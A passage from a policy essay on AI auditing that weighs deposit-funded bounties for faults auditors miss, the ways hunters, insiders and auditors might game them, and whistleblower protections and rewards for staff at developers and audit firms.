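A regulator could also invite outsiders to find what an auditor missed. The auditor would leave a deposit, and anyone who proved that an approved model had a serious fault within the audit's scope would receive part of it. In Bova's model, by contrast, bounties are the auditor's income. Few claims would mean either that auditors were doing their job or that outsiders couldn't see enough of the models to find faults.

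Suppose careful work costs an auditor an extra $200,000 and reduces the chance of a successful claim from 30% to 5%. The auditor gains from being careful if the deposit is more than $800,000. That seems achievable for faults in released models, where many people can search. The bounty would not make an auditor more careful about internal records that outsiders can't search.

Hunters might hold back a discovery in the hope of a larger reward, or submit many trivial faults. In Anthropic's bug test, the models also found 316 bugs that the researchers had not been looking for, and Help Net Security reports that maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. Someone would have to sort through such claims. An auditor's employee could secretly tell a friend about a fault and share the bounty, so the rules should exclude people connected to the audit. Auditors would also have a reason to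 narrow the scope of their reports until hardly any fault counted. Hunters who find a fault that could help someone build a weapon should report it privately, and be paid only if they stay silent until the developer has fixed it.

### Protection for staff who speak up

Some of the most important evidence never reaches a second auditor or a bounty hunter, but employees of the developer or the auditor may know about it. If ten people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If each person's chance rose to 15%, the chance of at least one report would be 80%. Protection from dismissal, a confidential channel to the regulator and help with legal costs could all make reporting more likely. California's AB 1405 already protects auditors' employees, but developers' employees need protection too.

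Money can strengthen an employee's incentive to report problems. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But a reward that grows with the penalty may tempt an employee to wait while the problem gets worse. A fixed payment for early reports would avoid this, though it would also attract more weak reports.

An employee facing dismissal for poor work might make a complaint to gain protection, so investigators need to check the evidence instead of relying only on the complainant's word. Employers can make leaks less likely by telling fewer people about bad results, but this also keeps the results from engineers who could fix the problem.
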